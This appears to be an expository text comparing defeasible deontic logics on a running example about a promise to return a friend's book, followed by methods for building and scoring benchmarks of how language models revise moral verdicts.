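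Weak permission is a poor basis for a reference verdict of "permitted". Nothing in our four rules forbids burning Sam's book, so burning it is weakly permitted. Unresolved conflicts also produce weak permissions. If one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, another obliges emergency vehicles to enter, and neither rule has priority, then an ambulance is weakly permitted both to enter and to stay out. A test should therefore distinguish cases where a rule permits the act from cases where no rule covers it or the rules conflict and the conflict is unresolved.

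### Compensation chains

To get an apology in case (e), we extend the Promise rule into a compensation chain:

*promise* ⇒O *return* ⊗ *apologise*

This means that if you promised, you ought to return the book, and if you violate that duty, you ought to apologise. A chain can have further duties, each of which applies when you violate the one before. The theory can use this rule to prove O *apologise* only if it has already proved both O *return* and ¬*return*.

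In case (e) the facts are *promise* and ¬*return*. The Promise rule applies, and the Clash and Extension rules both fail, so you had a duty to return the book. You didn't return it, so the chain moves to the next duty, which is to apologise. In (a) and (f) the theory refutes O *return*, so the chain stops there.

| Case at midnight | Facts besides *promise* and ¬*return* | Duty to return the book today | Duty to apologise |
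|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | *drowning*, *clash* | None; returning it was wrong | None |
| (e) | None | Yes, and you violated it | Yes |
| (f) | *extension* | None; you may keep it | None |

The two papers define violations differently. Under the 2012 definitions, a chain moves on to the next duty unless the facts state that you fulfilled the current one. A description that mentions your promise but not what you did next would therefore already imply that you owe an apology. The 2022 definitions require the theory to prove that you did not return the book. We use the 2022 condition because most one-line moral questions don't mention whether the act has taken place.

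Chains suit legal rules. An Australian statute of 2009 prohibits engaging in credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 units for doing so. Governatori and colleagues write this as a chain from the prohibition to the penalty, with a stronger rule that permits licence holders to engage in credit activities.

They also point out that a chain affects what counts as compliance. Suppose an invoice requires payment within seven days or, failing that, payment with 5% interest or, failing that, payment with 10% interest. A customer who pays with 10% interest has complied with the contract if we write it as one chain, but has violated two rules if we write it as three separate ones. For a contract the chain seems right, because the seller agreed to these terms. But a promise to return a friend's book doesn't normally mean "return the book or apologise", so someone who breaks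 it and apologises has still done wrong. For moral cases, then, we should count the broken duty as a violation even if an apology completes the chain.

### An explanation without an apology

Many people would agree with Ross that you still owe Sam something in case (a), perhaps just an explanation. The chain cannot produce this duty, because its later duties apply only after a violation, and there was none.

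We could instead add a separate rule, ¬*return* ⇒O *explain*. This is the classical way to write a contrary-to-duty obligation, and Governatori and colleagues note that such a rule can apply even when there was no duty to violate. That would be a fault in a rule about apologies, but it is what we want for explanations. As written, however, the rule also obliges people who never promised anything to explain themselves. Adding the promise as a premise corrects this:

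*promise*, ¬*return* ⇒O *explain*

You now owe Sam an explanation in (a), and an explanation and an apology in (e). The rule depends on the promise rather than on the duty proper to return the book, which fits Ross's view of prima facie duties. The rule also applies in (f), where an explanation seems unnecessary because Sam agreed to the delay, so we would add a defeater there.

The logic can therefore represent either view of case (a), and the test designer has to choose between them. If the designer leaves this rule out, a model may lose marks for answering that you should explain yourself to Sam, which Ross would have accepted.

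### The pragmatic oddity

In case (e) you have a duty to return the book today and a duty to apologise for not returning it. Each duty seems right on its own, but joining them gives a single duty to return the book and apologise for not returning it, which makes no sense.

Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named this problem the pragmatic oddity in 1996. In their example, there ought to be no dog, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign. There is a dog, so there ought to be a sign. Standard deontic logic takes what ought to be as what is true in every ideal world, so every ideal world has a warning sign and no dog.

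We could avoid the problem by never joining duties, but that is too strict. If you owe Sam a book and your mother a phone call, it seems plain that you ought to do both. Governatori and colleagues see nothing odd in the two duties being in force at once and object only to the joint duty, since nobody could comply with it. They allow two duties to combine if neither depends on the violation of the other. To prove O(a ∧ b), where ∧ means "and", the theory must

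1. prove O a, and still prove it after we delete ¬b from the facts along with every rule that could establish ¬b, and
2. prove O b, and still prove it after we delete ¬a in the same way.

When we delete ¬*return* from case (e), the chain no longer leads to the apology, so there is no joint duty to return the book and apologise. Now suppose you also spilled coffee on Sam's sofa, and a separate rule requires an apology for that. The duty to apologise then remains after the deletion, and it is reasonable to conclude that you ought to do both.

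Unlike an earlier version of the fix, the deletion test does not depend on the order of steps in a proof. The earlier version did not allow two duties to be joined if the violation of one appeared before the other duty. But in the sofa example, a proof can derive the apology either before or after it mentions the unreturned book, and the two orders give different answers.

It also gives sensible results for three duties. Suppose you promised Sam that you would return the book and call, did neither, and would owe an apology for either failure. You ought to return the book and apologise, since the apology could be for not calling, and you ought to call and apologise, since the apology could be for not returning the book. But you have no duty to do all three, because then you would have nothing to apologise for.

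This problem doesn't arise in a test that asks about each duty separately. If a test instead asks a model to list everything you ought to do in case (e), the scoring should accept an answer that lists both duties, without treating them as a contradiction or as a single instruction.

### The cost of a verdict

Governatori and colleagues showed in 2012 that computing every duty and permission in a defeasible deontic theory takes time proportional to the theory's size. The corresponding problem for Reiter's default logic is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. One reason for the difference is that each defeasible deontic theory has only one extension. We can compute it by starting from the facts and repeatedly adding whatever follows until nothing new appears, so we don't have to guess a set of conclusions and check it.

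Joint duties require more computation. From n simple statements we can form 2ⁿ conjunctions, too many to check. But checking any one takes only polynomial time, so Governatori and colleagues check just those that appear in the theory's rules. This efficiency is most useful for long sets of rules, such as those that language models write from legal text.

The logic is fast partly because its language is limited. In the earlier example, you promised dinner to each of two identical twins on the same night. If we write their claims as opposed and unranked rules, the theory proves no duty to dine with either twin. It also cannot prove a duty to dine with one or the other, because the language has no "or". We would have to add that duty as a separate rule.

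### Two recent ways to separate exceptions from violations

Default logic can also separate exceptions from violations if its rules carry more information. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, begin with a case from Plato's *Republic* much like ours. You ought to return what you borrowed, but perhaps not if it is a weapon and its owner has since gone mad. In their calculus, each step of a derivation carries a list of conditions that must be provable and a list of constraints that must not be provable.

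Piazza and Sabatini represent an exception as a constraint. For example, you ought not to eat with your fingers, unless the meal is asparagus. When someone serves you asparagus, we can still derive the duty, but the derivation fails the check on its constraints, and they call it a paraproof. Violating a duty doesn't trigger such a constraint, so it doesn't cancel the duty. In their parking example, one rule forbids double-parking, and another requires you to pay a fine for it, but only if the prohibition is in force.

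We can treat Sam's book in the same way. If we list the drowning child as a constraint on the promise rule, then in (a) you have no duty to return the book, so you owe no apology. In (e) the duty stands and you violated it, so you owe the apology. The calculus can also turn an exception into a permission, as (f) requires.

Whoever writes the rules still has to decide whether a duty holds after it has been violated. In another example, Piazza and Sabatini describe a manager who ought to review a budget and, if she doesn't, ought not to submit it. Here they require duties to be consistent with the facts, so the duty to review the budget holds only if we leave out the fact that she didn't review it. We had to use the same workaround for Horty's logic. The parking rules omit this requirement. With it, the fine would never be due, because the prohibition on double-parking contradicts the fact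 that you double-parked.

Piazza and Sabatini leave priorities to later work, so in case (a) we have to list the exception ourselves. When one rule is more specific than another, they compare the rules in pairs and add the special condition as a constraint on the general rule. For example, you ought not to kill a dog, but you ought to kill it if it is attacking a child, so the attack becomes a constraint on the general prohibition. This procedure does not cover (a) unless we write a rule for people who have promised and also see a child drowning, because seeing a drowning child is not a special case of having made a promise. Without the exception, their calculus would support each duty separately, because it accepts whatever is in at least one extension. They defend this by arguing that a more sceptical logic would exclude too many duties.

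Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, offers a general test for exceptions. This approach ranks possible worlds by how ideal they are, and a world is worse if it violates more duties, in the sense that it violates all those that another world does and some others too. One conditional duty overrides another if

1. it is impossible to fulfil both,
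2. its condition is more specific, and
3. its condition is consistent with fulfilling the other duty.

The third clause excludes contrary-to-duty obligations. An example is the pair of rules that you ought not to kill, and that if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. The second rule is more specific and conflicts with the first, so it satisfies the first two clauses. But nobody who kills can also fulfil the duty not to kill, so the second rule is not an exception to the first.

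The same test sorts our cases correctly. If you promised to return the book and a child is drowning, you ought to save the child. You could return the book while the child drowns, so this rule passes all three clauses and overrides the promise. If you promised and did not return the book, you ought to apologise for not returning it. This rule fails the third clause, because you can't return the book in a situation where you don't return it, so it does not override the promise. A world violates a duty only if no overriding duty applies there, so you violated your promise in (e) but not in (a).

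The definition is slightly more lenient than Parent's informal account of it. In the informal account, an overriding duty excuses you if you comply with it, but in the definition it excuses you as long as it applies. If you ignored both the child and the book and went to the cinema, then by this definition you would have violated only the duty to save the child.

Parent also ranks worlds by how normal they are, to solve a problem with older logics of ideal worlds. Suppose nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but people do in the best worlds where there is asparagus. Then the best worlds contain no asparagus, so these logics absurdly imply that you ought not to be served it. Parent instead counts following the exception as no worse than following the general rule, and judges each duty by the most normal worlds in which its condition holds. Being served asparagus is unusual, so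 the general duty not to eat with your fingers still holds. Likewise, we can say that people who promise to return a book ought to return it, and still deny that you ought to return yours in case (a).

So far this works only when one rule is more specific than another. Parent leaves priorities between duties, and permissions that act as exceptions, to future work, so the approach can't yet handle Sam's extension in (f). Deciding whether a duty follows may also take more computation than in Governatori's logic. For a version without the normality ranking, Parent shows that this problem is at most at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the same level as default logic.

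## Cases in which the logics disagree about the right verdict

Most versions of the case of Sam's book contain one reason to return it, at most one reason not to, and an obvious ranking between them. The logics nearly always agree on these versions. They can disagree when a case has a third reason or a doubtful fact, even if everyone accepts the same rules and ranking. A model that departs from the reference verdict in such a case may just be following a different, perhaps better, logic.

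### Whether a defeated reason comes back

In case (b) the lifeguard's arrival restores your duty to return the book, and nobody disputes that. A harder case arises if you ruin the book. Suppose there are three rules, each outranking the one before it:

- If you ruin a borrowed book, you ought to pay at least £20.
- If the book was already worn, you ought to pay less than £10.
- If you ruined it on purpose, you ought to pay at least £10.

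Sam's book was worn, and you ruined it on purpose. The rule about purpose defeats the rule about wear, which was the only rule blocking the £20 rule. If the £20 rule now applies again, you owe at least £20. Otherwise you owe at least £10.

Horty's simple and full definitions of defeat give different answers here. Under the simple definition, the rule about wear still defeats the £20 rule after losing to the rule about purpose, so you owe at least £10. Under the full definition, the rule about wear defeats the £20 rule only if we can consistently add the rule about wear to the scenario. The scenario already contains the stronger rule about purpose, which contradicts the rule about wear, so the £20 rule is not defeated.

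Horty argued against this kind of reinstatement in *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001). In one example, Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in department X have at least half a million. More specific rules take priority. If the rule about department X reinstates the rule about employees in general, we have to conclude that a new employee in department X is a millionaire, which nothing in the example justifies.

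Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, agrees that this conclusion is wrong but blames the way Horty represents the case. New employees are an exception to the generalisation about employees whichever department they join, so the representation needs a rule that switches the generalisation off for them. The rule about department X then defeats the rule about new employees without switching the generalisation back on.

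Prakken wants to keep reinstatement because other cases seem to need it. Suppose that up to six years in prison is acceptable for theft, that more than three years is unacceptable for theft out of poverty, and that only more than four years is acceptable for theft during a riot. If someone steals out of poverty during a riot, Prakken thinks the sentence should be between four and six years, which requires reinstating the six-year limit. Reasons about punishment perhaps only outweigh one another, whereas statistics about a subgroup replace statistics about the whole group.

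The right verdict on Sam's worn book depends on the reasons behind the rules. If £20 is the price of a good copy, a worn copy was never worth that much, so the £20 rule should not apply to it. If the lower figure was a concession to careless borrowers, a borrower who ruins the book on purpose forfeits the concession and owes the full £20.

The weakness in Prakken's reply is that whoever writes the rules may need to know the right answer before deciding which rules to switch off. Prakken acknowledges this, warns against "tinkering with the formalisation" to get a desired result, and calls for general principles for choosing a formalisation.

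None of this affects case (b), because the lifeguard removes the duty to rescue rather than outweighing it. Prakken calls this indirect reinstatement and notes that Horty rejects only the direct kind.

### When a fact is in doubt

Suppose two friends whom you trust equally disagree about whether Sam stole the book. If he did, the theft overrides your promise. *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* calls a statement ambiguous if one chain of reasoning supports it, another supports its negation, and the ranking does not resolve the conflict. The statement that Sam stole the book is ambiguous in this sense.

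Under ambiguity blocking, we have not established the theft, so the theft rule does not apply and you ought to return the book. Governatori's defeasible deontic logic, in the version with compensation chains, works this way. Under ambiguity propagation, the unrefuted accusation does not establish the theft but still stops the promise rule, so there is no verdict about returning the book. Default logic also gives no verdict if we accept only what all extensions share, since Sam is a thief in one extension and not in the other.

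Prakken illustrates the case for propagation with Dixon, who is a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers tend to be pacifists and Republicans tend not to be, and neither generalisation is stronger. Dixon lives in Chicago, which in the example is a reason to think he has a gun, but pacifism would be a stronger reason to think he doesn't. Blocking leads to the conclusion that he has a gun, which seems too confident when he may well be a pacifist. Logicians call the argument that he is a pacifist a zombie, because we can neither accept it nor dismiss it. Propagation also produces fewer conclusions, which *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* suggests may be preferable when a wrong conclusion has serious consequences.

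An argument for blocking is that a court cannot leave every later question open just because one is undecided. *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2023) describes a case in which one piece of evidence indicates that a defendant was responsible for a crime and an equally reliable piece indicates the opposite. Someone who is responsible is guilty, but the law presumes that people are not guilty. Someone wrongly accused is entitled to compensation, and otherwise no compensation is due.

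| Question | Blocking | Propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the defendant responsible? | Undecided | Undecided |
| Is the defendant guilty? | No | Undecided |
| Is compensation due? | Yes | Undecided |

Neither set of answers is satisfactory. Blocking gives the right verdict on guilt, but it also implies that someone who has not been shown to be innocent should be compensated. Propagation does not even settle the verdict on guilt.

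Governatori and Maher (2017), in *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, propose labelling each premise with the standard of proof it requires. The compensation rule then applies only if "not guilty" is provable under propagation, which they associate with proof beyond reasonable doubt. "Not guilty" isn't provable under propagation here, so the rule doesn't apply. If we then decide compensation itself under blocking, the ordinary rule against compensation prevails. The court can still acquit the defendant under blocking.

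Governatori and Rotolo extend this approach to conflicts between duties. In 2019 Italy banned the rescue ship Sea Watch 3 from its ports. Its captain, Carola Rackete, entered the port of Lampedusa anyway to complete a rescue, saying that the international law of the sea required it. A judge later agreed, but suppose that neither the duty to rescue nor the ban prevailed over the other. Suppose also that an official commits a crime by forcing a ship to carry out a rescue that it was permitted not to perform.

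Under blocking, we can derive neither a duty to rescue nor a duty to refrain, so both acts are weakly permitted. An official who forced the rescue would then be a criminal simply because two laws conflicted. Governatori and Rotolo argue that criminal law should not allow this, since doubt should favour the accused. They would exclude a weak permission only when someone's punishment depends on it.

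### One conclusion from incompatible reasons

Suppose you promised to return the book "by the weekend". This could mean by Friday night or by Sunday night, and nothing favours either reading. It is now Monday and you still have the book.

Default logic gives two extensions, one for each reading, and you broke your promise in both. The breach is therefore a floating conclusion, like the inheritance in Horty's yacht example. *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) explains that directly sceptical logics, including standard defeasible logic, do not allow floating conclusions. Because the two readings conflict, these logics establish neither deadline, so they do not establish that you missed one.

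Default logic seems right here. Prakken makes a similar point about a judge with two interpretations of a legal norm. If someone has committed a tort under both, the judge has no reason to choose between them.

But suppose one witness says a suspect stabbed the victim, and another says the suspect shot the victim. Both accounts imply that the suspect killed the victim, yet each gives you a reason to distrust the other. Prakken and Horty agree that you should not accept the conclusion. In *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, Horty (2002) uses such conclusions to argue that we should not automatically accept whatever every extension supports. Accepting it is reasonable if one of the extensions must be right, as with the two readings of your promise, but both witnesses could be wrong.

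Prakken would again change the representation, by adding a rule that when two witnesses contradict each other, neither statement is a reason to believe its content. The killing then no longer follows. The same rule would settle the disputed theft of Sam's book. Because your friends contradict each other, their reports would give you no reason to believe the theft happened, so your promise would still hold. *On floating conclusions* proposes a more general policy of accepting floating conclusions by default but allowing for reasons to reject them.

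Prakken also doubts how much we can learn from intuitions about these examples. A single counterexample shows that a pattern of deductive inference is invalid, but someone who rejects a defeasible conclusion may have assumed, without saying so, a further fact that defeats it. In Horty's yacht example, a reader might assume that people usually tell the truth about their intentions and then suspect that the parents told each child something different. A model that declines to draw a floating conclusion may have made a similar assumption, so its verdict alone does not show which rule it followed.

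### Two weak reasons against a stronger one

Suppose you promised Sam that you would return a book. Your neighbour would like company this afternoon, and your brother would like help packing. Doing either would keep you from returning the book, and your promise outranks each request taken separately. May you break the promise if both of them ask?

In Horty's logic and in defeasible deontic logic, the promise defeats each request, so you still ought to return the book. But the two requests together might seem to matter more than a day's delay. Logicians call this combining of reasons accrual. In Nair and Horty's example, Max has been invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. He would not make the trip to see only one of his old aunts, Olive or Petunia, but the chance to see both makes it worthwhile. Ranking the reasons individually gives the wrong result here, while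 adding their weights would give the right one.

We could add a separate rule for the case in which both people ask and rank it above the promise, but we would have to explain where its rank comes from. Nair and Horty find it implausible that the combined reason has nothing to do with its parts. Yet deriving the combined reason from its parts isn't straightforward, because reasons can interfere with each other. For example, two symptoms may each suggest a different disease that the same drug treats, but together suggest a third disease for which the drug is inappropriate. In 2014 Nair and Horty knew of no successful general account of how to derive combined reasons.

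*On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) offers a simple form of accrual based on counting. An argument is more acceptable if two arguments counter each attack on it than if only one does. But counting cannot explain the drug case, where the second symptom removes the support the first one gave. It also doesn't measure how much two small favours matter compared with a promise.

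Logics also differ when there are two reasons on each side. In the earlier example, your promise outranks only your wish to finish the book, and Sam's exam outranks only your sister's wish to borrow it. Defeasible deontic logic lets the promise and the exam win together, which logicians call team defeat. A logic that requires a single reason to beat all its rivals gives no verdict. Team defeat has the advantage that every objection has been answered, but nobody has explained why your promise to Sam should prevail over your sister's wish, or Sam's exam over your wish.

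*Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) treats team defeat and the handling of ambiguity as independent choices, which gives four defeasible logics whatever moral rules are used.

### Whether to apply the strongest rule first

Rankings can also produce different verdicts because one duty may trigger another. Suppose there are again three rules, from weakest to strongest:

1. On Saturdays you ought to visit your grandmother.
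2. You promised Sam to be home by six, so you ought to be.
3. If you visit your grandmother, you ought to stay until seven to give her some medicine.

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) compares three procedures on a puzzle in which a captain, a major and a colonel give orders about heating and an open window. The procedures give three different answers about what to do.

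| Procedure | Visit your grandmother? | Where should you be at six? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Yes | At home |
| Reduction | Yes | With your grandmother |
| Optimization | Not required | At home |

Greedy repeatedly applies the strongest rule whose condition you have already established, unless its conclusion contradicts something you have accepted. The medicine rule does not apply at first, because you have not yet concluded that you ought to visit. So you apply the promise and then the rule about visiting. You then can't apply the medicine rule, because its conclusion contradicts something you have already accepted.

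Reduction starts with a guess at the final set of duties. You find every rule that applies given that guess, apply those rules in order of strength, and check that the result matches the guess. It does match if the guess is that you ought to visit and stay until seven. Horty's definition gives the same duties, because the duty to visit triggers the medicine rule, which then defeats the promise.

Optimization goes through the rules from strongest to weakest and keeps each one you can obey together with those already kept. You can obey both the medicine rule and the promise by not visiting, so you drop the weakest rule.

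Under Greedy, you visit your grandmother and leave without giving her the medicine. That result is unattractive, but letting the promise prevail can be defended. Your only reason to be there at six is a visit that matters less than the promise, so the case for staying is only as strong as its weakest step. Reduction instead judges that case by its last step, the medicine rule. Liao and colleagues prove that, when the ranking is total, Greedy corresponds to comparing arguments by their weakest step and Reduction to comparing them by their last. For someone still planning the day, Optimization seems the most sensible of the three, because its verdict violates only the least important rule.

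The disagreement disappears if we add that you are already at your grandmother's. The medicine rule then applies from the start, and all three procedures imply that you ought to stay until seven.

Translating rules into arguments does not show which procedure is right. In *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic*, Young, Modgil and Rodrigues (2015) exactly reproduced the results of Brewka's prioritised logic using arguments, but had to choose a suitable way of ranking those arguments to do it.

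### Sorting the six facts

A test should mark a model's verdict wrong only if the serious logics agree on a different verdict, or if the test has stated which reading applies. The logics may derive that verdict in different ways. Horty and Prakken, for example, disagree about reinstatement but agree that we should not call the new Microsoft employee a millionaire.

Two logics disagree about a case only if both can represent it. Horty's logic, for example, gives the wrong verdict in case (e) only because it was not designed for violations. By this standard, the logics agree on the main verdict for each of the six added facts, given that saving a life outranks keeping a promise. Two of the facts also raise contested questions.

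| Added fact | Agreed verdict | Reason | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Drowning child | Save the child; no duty to return the book | One reason on each side, with a clear ranking | Whether you owe Sam an explanation |
| (b) Someone else saves the child | Return the book | The reason for the exception has gone | Nothing |
| (c) Sam stole the book | No duty to return it to Sam | The theft defeats the promise, whether by outweighing or disabling it | Whether the duty returns if the library has closed and nobody else has a claim |
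| (d) Blue cover | Return the book | No rule mentions the colour | Nothing |
| (e) Kept without excuse | You broke a duty and owe an apology | Logics designed for violations keep the duty in force | Nothing |
| (f) Sam extends the deadline | You may keep the book or return it today | The duty has lapsed and nothing forbids either act | Nothing |

The closed library in (c) is contested because Ross's view and Dancy's give different answers. The other disputes arise only when we add more to these cases, and we can often settle them with a sentence in the description. If your friends disagree about the theft, we can state that you should keep a promise until someone proves a reason not to, or that you should never hand over a book that might be stolen. If your neighbour and your brother both ask you to stay, we can state whether the two requests together outweigh the promise.

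## Building and scoring a test of verdict revision

The six facts about Sam's book and their agreed verdicts make a small test. You could describe the promise to a language model, add the facts, and compare its answers with the table. A larger test works the same way, except that a program computes the reference verdicts and the tester asks each question many times.

The tester can put the rules and their ranking in the prompt and check whether the model applies them, or describe only the case and check whether the model's own verdicts fit any one ranking. A model could follow stated rules perfectly and still have no stable ranking of its own. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between reasoning strictly from given premises and everyday reasoning, which also uses knowledge of the world.

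### From rules to prompts

The tester first writes the rules, ranks them, chooses a logic and lists the facts that may vary. Existing material can help, such as *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), which adapts a benchmark designed for programs that reason in defeasible logic.

The facts in a test should not reveal the answer. The phrase "without excuse" in fact (e) implies that no exception applies, so the test version should state only that you kept the book. The six facts then allow 3 × 2⁴ = 48 combinations. Fact (b) makes sense only with (a), so a description can include neither, (a) alone, or both, and each of the other four facts can be present or absent.

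A solver (a program that implements the chosen logic) computes the reference verdict for each combination, including those that someone writing the answers by hand might get wrong. For example, if a child was drowning, a lifeguard got there first, and you kept the book anyway, you violated your duty to return it and owe Sam an apology. If the logics disagree about a combination, the tester should drop it or state in the prompt which reading applies.

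Solvers can contain mistakes too, so Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) compared the solver for *ArgGYM*, their benchmark for reasoning with conflicting arguments, with one that another team had written independently. The two solvers gave the same answers across 11,400 evaluations of theories. They differed in how they identify rules with identical content, but switching solvers changed no overall score by more than 0.1 percentage points. Deveci and colleagues also reject any generated problem that lacks the kind of reasoning it should test. For reinstatement, a tester could check that removing the lifeguard from the facts changes the verdict.

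Next, the tester writes several prompts for each combination, with different wordings. A language model can do this, but people should check the results. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a model rewrite dilemmas from an internet forum, and two people checked 100 of the new versions. Both judged that all 100 preserved the central conflict, and 94% passed all five checks. The problems were small, such as a change of tone or an awkwardly placed sentence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded the rewriting model from the test because models may favour text they produced.

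Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning as one check on their edited scenarios. A test based on logic needs a stricter check, because one word can add a fact. "Only you can save the child" is not equivalent to "you can save the child", but dropping "only" might hardly affect the similarity score. One way to catch such changes is to give the checkers the list of facts, but not the reference verdict, and ask which facts each prompt states.

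In a stated-rule test, a model may get the right answer without using the rules, because its default answer is to save a drowning child. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, avoid a similar problem by using invented words such as "Kitylu", about which a model has no facts to recall. In a moral test we can instead reverse the ranking, so that the promise outranks the rescue and the reference verdict is that you ought to return the book. A model that still answers "save the child" is not applying the stated rules. But we then have to ask what follows from the rules, because if we ask what you ought to do, saving the child is a good answer.

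The answer options should include "the rules do not settle this" as well as obligatory, permitted and wrong. The solver that Sadhu and colleagues use likewise returns "unknown" when the facts support neither a conclusion nor its negation. The tester should separately ask whether you violated a duty and whether you owe an apology. Otherwise, a model could correctly answer that you had to return the book in case (e) without identifying anything you did wrong.

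### Fresh sessions and running conversations

The tester can put each combination to the model in a fresh session, with no memory of the others. Sauter and Schirmer collect 60 answers for each scenario this way. They use three forms of the question, present the two possible answers in both orders, and repeat each prompt ten times.

Some answers will be refusals or lack a clear verdict. When a model gives no valid answer to one form of a question, Sauter and Schirmer enter a probability of 0.5 for that form. This would be misleading in a test of revision. Suppose a model is certain that you should return the book in the base case but refuses to answer the drowning-child case. Its probability would seem to fall from 1 to 0.5, even though it had not revised its verdict. It is better to count refusals and badly formatted answers separately, as Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) do in *DeFAb*,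 a set of reasoning tasks based on biological knowledge. Only 36 of the 1,054 failures they recorded were correctly formatted answers with faulty logic.

Alternatively, the tester can add one fact at a time in a running conversation and ask for a verdict after each. Only this method tests whether a model revises an answer it has already given. In a fresh session the model never gave the base verdict, so comparing sessions shows whether its verdicts on different cases are consistent. If the same facts produce different verdicts in the two settings, the earlier turns have probably affected the verdict.

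Sadhu and colleagues use conversations in which a solver computes the correct answer after every turn. They can choose the order of the facts, for example by placing a defeating fact early to see whether the model later restores the conclusion. In some tasks they also ask the model whether the latest fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. This can show that a model noticed that a fact was relevant but did not act on it. Because one question might influence the answer to the other, they also made a version with the two questions reversed.

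They then compare accuracy on confirming and defeating facts, using only turns at which the model already accepted the conclusion:

bias gap = accuracy on confirming facts − accuracy on defeating facts

For example, a model might answer that you ought to return Sam's book and then be told either that Sam needs it for an exam or that Sam stole it. A positive gap means that the model handles facts like the exam better than facts like the theft. The model's own previous answer matters here, even if it was wrong, because the aim is to measure resistance to changing it.

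A tester could also ask the model to write the exception itself. The revision tasks in *DeFAb* give a model a set of rules and an observation that contradicts one of their predictions, and the model has to add an exception. A program then recomputes what follows from the rules. The contradicted prediction must disappear and all the others must remain. Cooper and colleagues record these two results both separately and together.

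They found that an exception mentioning only the individual in the observation can pass their test, and simple programs that made such local repairs solved all 336 tasks in the evaluation. In our example, a model could write "you ought to return what you borrowed, unless it is Sam's book and today is Tuesday". They propose adding some cases that the exception should cover and some that it should not. We could add one case where you promised to return an umbrella to someone else but a child is drowning, and another where you promised to return Sam's book but would rather watch a film. The exception about Tuesday wrongly leaves out the first case, and "unless something else comes up" wrongly covers the second.

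### Counting changes and non-changes

Let p(x) be the probability that a model says you ought to return the book in case x, which we estimate by averaging over repeats and forms of the question. If we add a fact v, the shift in verdict probability is

shift = p(x + v) − p(x).

A flip occurs when the model's most frequent verdict changes, and the flip rate is the share of cases with a flip. The two measures can give quite different impressions, as these invented numbers show.

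| Added fact | p before | p after | Shift | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Drowning child | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.40 | No |
| (d) Blue cover | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.04 | Yes |

The drowning child affected this model ten times as much as the colour of the cover, but only the colour produced a flip. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also report boundary mass, the share of cases in which p is within a small distance of 0.5 before the change. If boundary mass is high, many flips may come from verdicts that were already nearly balanced.

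A flip rate is also hard to interpret unless we know how many verdicts should have changed. On the question of whether you must return the book today, (a), (c) and (f) should change the base verdict and the other three facts should not. A model that always changes the base verdict and a model that never does therefore both get 50% on the added facts. Reporting correct changes and correct non-changes separately distinguishes them, since the first model scores 100% and 0%, and the second scores 0% and 100%.

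Whole-pattern accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gets the base verdict and all the later verdicts right. Suppose a model gets each verdict right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It then gets all seven verdicts right in 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of cases. So a low whole-pattern score doesn't by itself show that a model has trouble combining facts. If the errors aren't independent, whole-pattern accuracy can range from 30%, when no case contains more than one error, to 90%, when all the errors fall in the same 10% of cases.

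We can treat wordings in the same way and give credit for a verdict only if the model reaches it under every wording. If a model is right 90% of the time under each of four wordings, this worst-case score is between 60% and 90%, or about 66% if the errors are independent. Adding a wording can lower the score but never raise it, so we should compare models only on the same set of wordings.

To estimate a score's uncertainty, the tester should resample whole cases rather than individual answers, because sixty answers about one case are less informative than one answer about each of sixty cases. Sadhu and colleagues similarly resample whole conversations.

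### How much of the change is noise

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is repeated. A flip rate at or below the noise floor is no evidence that the added fact had any effect.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimate noise in two ways. They ran each original dilemma three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. For 200 dilemmas they also collected 15 answers each and calculated the normalised entropy,

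NE = −(1 / log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. This is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives every verdict equally often.

The tester has to calculate the noise floor in the same way as the flip rate. If a model gives one verdict on a case 90% of the time and the other verdict 10% of the time, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, and three runs will fail to agree unanimously 27% of the time. A new run will differ from the majority of three earlier runs about 12% of the time. This last figure is the noise floor for the method of van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who compare a single run of each rewritten dilemma with the majority verdict from three runs of the original. A flip rate of 20% would be well above that floor, but a tester who compared it with the 27% would mistake it for noise.

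The noise floor also depends on the cases and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Sauter and Schirmer set it to 1, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva to 0.4. A noise floor measured with other cases or at another temperature may therefore be too high or too low.

### Looking for a ranking that fits

In an unstated-rule test, the tester doesn't know how the model ranks its reasons, or whether it has a ranking. A simple way to find out is to set duties against each other in pairs. Suppose a model's verdicts favour visiting a friend in hospital over returning Sam's book, returning the book over waiting with a locked-out neighbour, and waiting with the neighbour over visiting the friend. These verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking fits them, whereas at least one ranking fits any set of verdicts without a cycle.

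Three duties are too few for a serious test. They make three pairs and eight possible sets of verdicts, six of which fit a ranking, so a model answering at random would pass 75% of the time. Seven duties make 21 pairs and 2,097,152 possible sets of verdicts, of which only 5,040, or 0.24%, fit a ranking.

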